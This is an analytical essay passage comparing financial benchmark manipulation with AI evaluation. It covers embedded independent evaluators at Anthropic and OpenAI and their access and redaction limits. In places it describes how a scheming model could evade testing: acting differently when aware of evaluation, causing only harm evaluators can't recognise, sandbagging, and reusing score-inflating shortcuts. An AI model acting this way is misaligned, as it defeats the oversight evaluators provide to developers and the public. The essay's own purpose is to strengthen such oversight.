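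The ICE Swap Rate is based on market snapshots taken at random times. Choosing AI tests at random offers similar protection only if the tests also look like real use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the group's earlier work with OpenAI showed models behaving differently when they were aware of evaluation or oversight. Even realistic tests fail against harm that the evaluator can't recognise, and a misaligned model could limit itself to harm of that kind.

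Kovařík and colleagues argue against waiting for more evidence of scheming, because people might not notice it when it happened and solutions take time. Others expect the problem to be easy because evaluators will always be able to make tests realistic or detect scheming from a model's internal workings. Kovařík and colleagues consider this speculation about future methods and models. They add that a model might also adapt to inspection of its internals, though this could be harder than passing an ordinary test.

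The opposite objection is that testing will fail against far more capable models, so improving it creates a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence for this inconclusive and call for more research. That is reasonable, but false confidence remains a danger in the meantime. They also warn against applying their simplified results to real systems, where a model may have clues or ways to avoid detection that the calculation leaves out.

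### Evaluators inside the companies

The independent administrator of a market benchmark collects the inputs and calculates the benchmark. AI developers still write their own risk reports, and outside evaluators check parts of them, so the evaluators' role is closer to an auditor's than to a benchmark administrator's.

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six team members have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026) but can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). In an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua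 and Barnes disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, although it did neither.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce sets out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

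| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with selected models, tests and records |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
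| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | Whether its findings depend on redacted evidence | How redactions affect its conclusions, and any refusal to confirm | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

The last row matters because readers can at least learn how much they are missing. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore know that they have to trust METR's judgement.

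Even so, the arrangement revealed something the developer's public report had not. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares Anthropic's public statement in August, that AI was speeding up its research but "not yet by a factor of 2", with the private version that METR read. The private estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator. Readers of the public statement could tell that the estimate was below two, but not how close it was. Outsiders can better assess a figure just under a round number if someone independent has seen the calculation, though being just under isn't evidence that anyone skewed the figure.

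OpenAI's arrangements are more restricted. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can see OpenAI's internal Slack messages. LIBOR investigators relied on this kind of evidence. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

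Within weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing the assessment's scope. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", and that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could leave Apollo without a definite finding.

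Timing is a further weakness. Transluce can publish results only on released models, so any public criticism will come after OpenAI has benefited from the release. Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This can stop others from exploiting a fault, but it delays the report without delaying the release. However, Transluce's full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them sooner.

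The four assessors will also assess different things. Apollo will look for attempts to subvert oversight, Goodfire will study models' internals, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will review the company's own alignment tests. Together they will cover more than four independent readings of the same number would, but if one assessor makes a mistake, the others may have no comparable result to check it against.

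In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR lacks the staff, independence and authority to restrain Anthropic, which can withdraw any powers it grants METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. By contrast, British administrators of market benchmarks need authorisation from a public regulator.

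There is also no settled way to pay for evaluation. Transluce accepts computing power, equipment and workspace from OpenAI, but no other payment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. The money could relieve the staff shortage, but a large commercial partnership with the developer makes the evaluator's independence harder to establish.

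Auditors need a claim they can check and an accepted way to check it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that neither exists yet for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies report results on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Making auditors independent wouldn't solve this by itself, just as an independent administrator could not have made answers to LIBOR's hypothetical question easier to verify.

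### Where the comparison fails

When someone pushes a share's price above its value, others can profit by selling the share, which brings the price back down. Nobody earns money directly by correcting an inflated AI score. Competitors have a reason to expose one, as in the dispute over Chatbot Arena, but the developer may keep the evidence they need private, and exposing the score doesn't automatically correct it.

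Market prices can also be checked later, as when researchers looked for price reversals after the currency fix. A model that passes a test through a shortcut will probably pass the same way the next day, so its score would not reverse.

An evaluator can partly make up for this by repeating a test thousands of times and changing one detail at a time, whereas a regulator cannot rerun the 4 p.m. London fix with one dealer absent. Repetition reduces random error but not a consistent distortion. If a model could complete 60 percent of tasks but holds back to 50 percent, 10,000 runs will give a result within about one point of 50. Reruns can reveal the distortion only if the evaluator changes something that affects it, such as a clue that the model is being tested.

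Rules for combining inputs can't correct such a distortion in an AI evaluation either, because one model may answer every question. If it scores ten points too low on each part, the mean, median and trimmed mean all fall by ten points.

However, an evaluator can inspect a model in ways that no regulator can inspect a trader. In an exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. Evaluators can also compare versions of a model from different stages of training.

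This evidence also has limits. Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Kovařík and colleagues note that Neel Nanda, a prominent researcher on models' internal workings, has expressed concern about how well methods for studying those workings can detect deception.

A trader who pushes a closing price has to risk money again the next day, but a model that has learned a shortcut can use it on every similar task, and so can all its copies. If a shortcut costs 900 to find and inflates 300 scores worth 100 each, the cost per score is 3. If getting caught loses nothing beyond the value of the score, audits would have to catch more than 97 percent of the inflated scores to make the shortcut unprofitable.

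But repeated use of a shortcut also leaves more evidence. If an overseer has an independent 1 percent chance of catching each use, the chance of catching at least one of 300 uses is about 95 percent. The overseer can then search stored records for the same shortcut, correct every affected score and close the loophole for all later tests.

Outside evaluators can do these things only if they have access to the records and the model. Market regulators can compel a firm to hand over its messages and trades, but Transluce can only ask OpenAI for more access.
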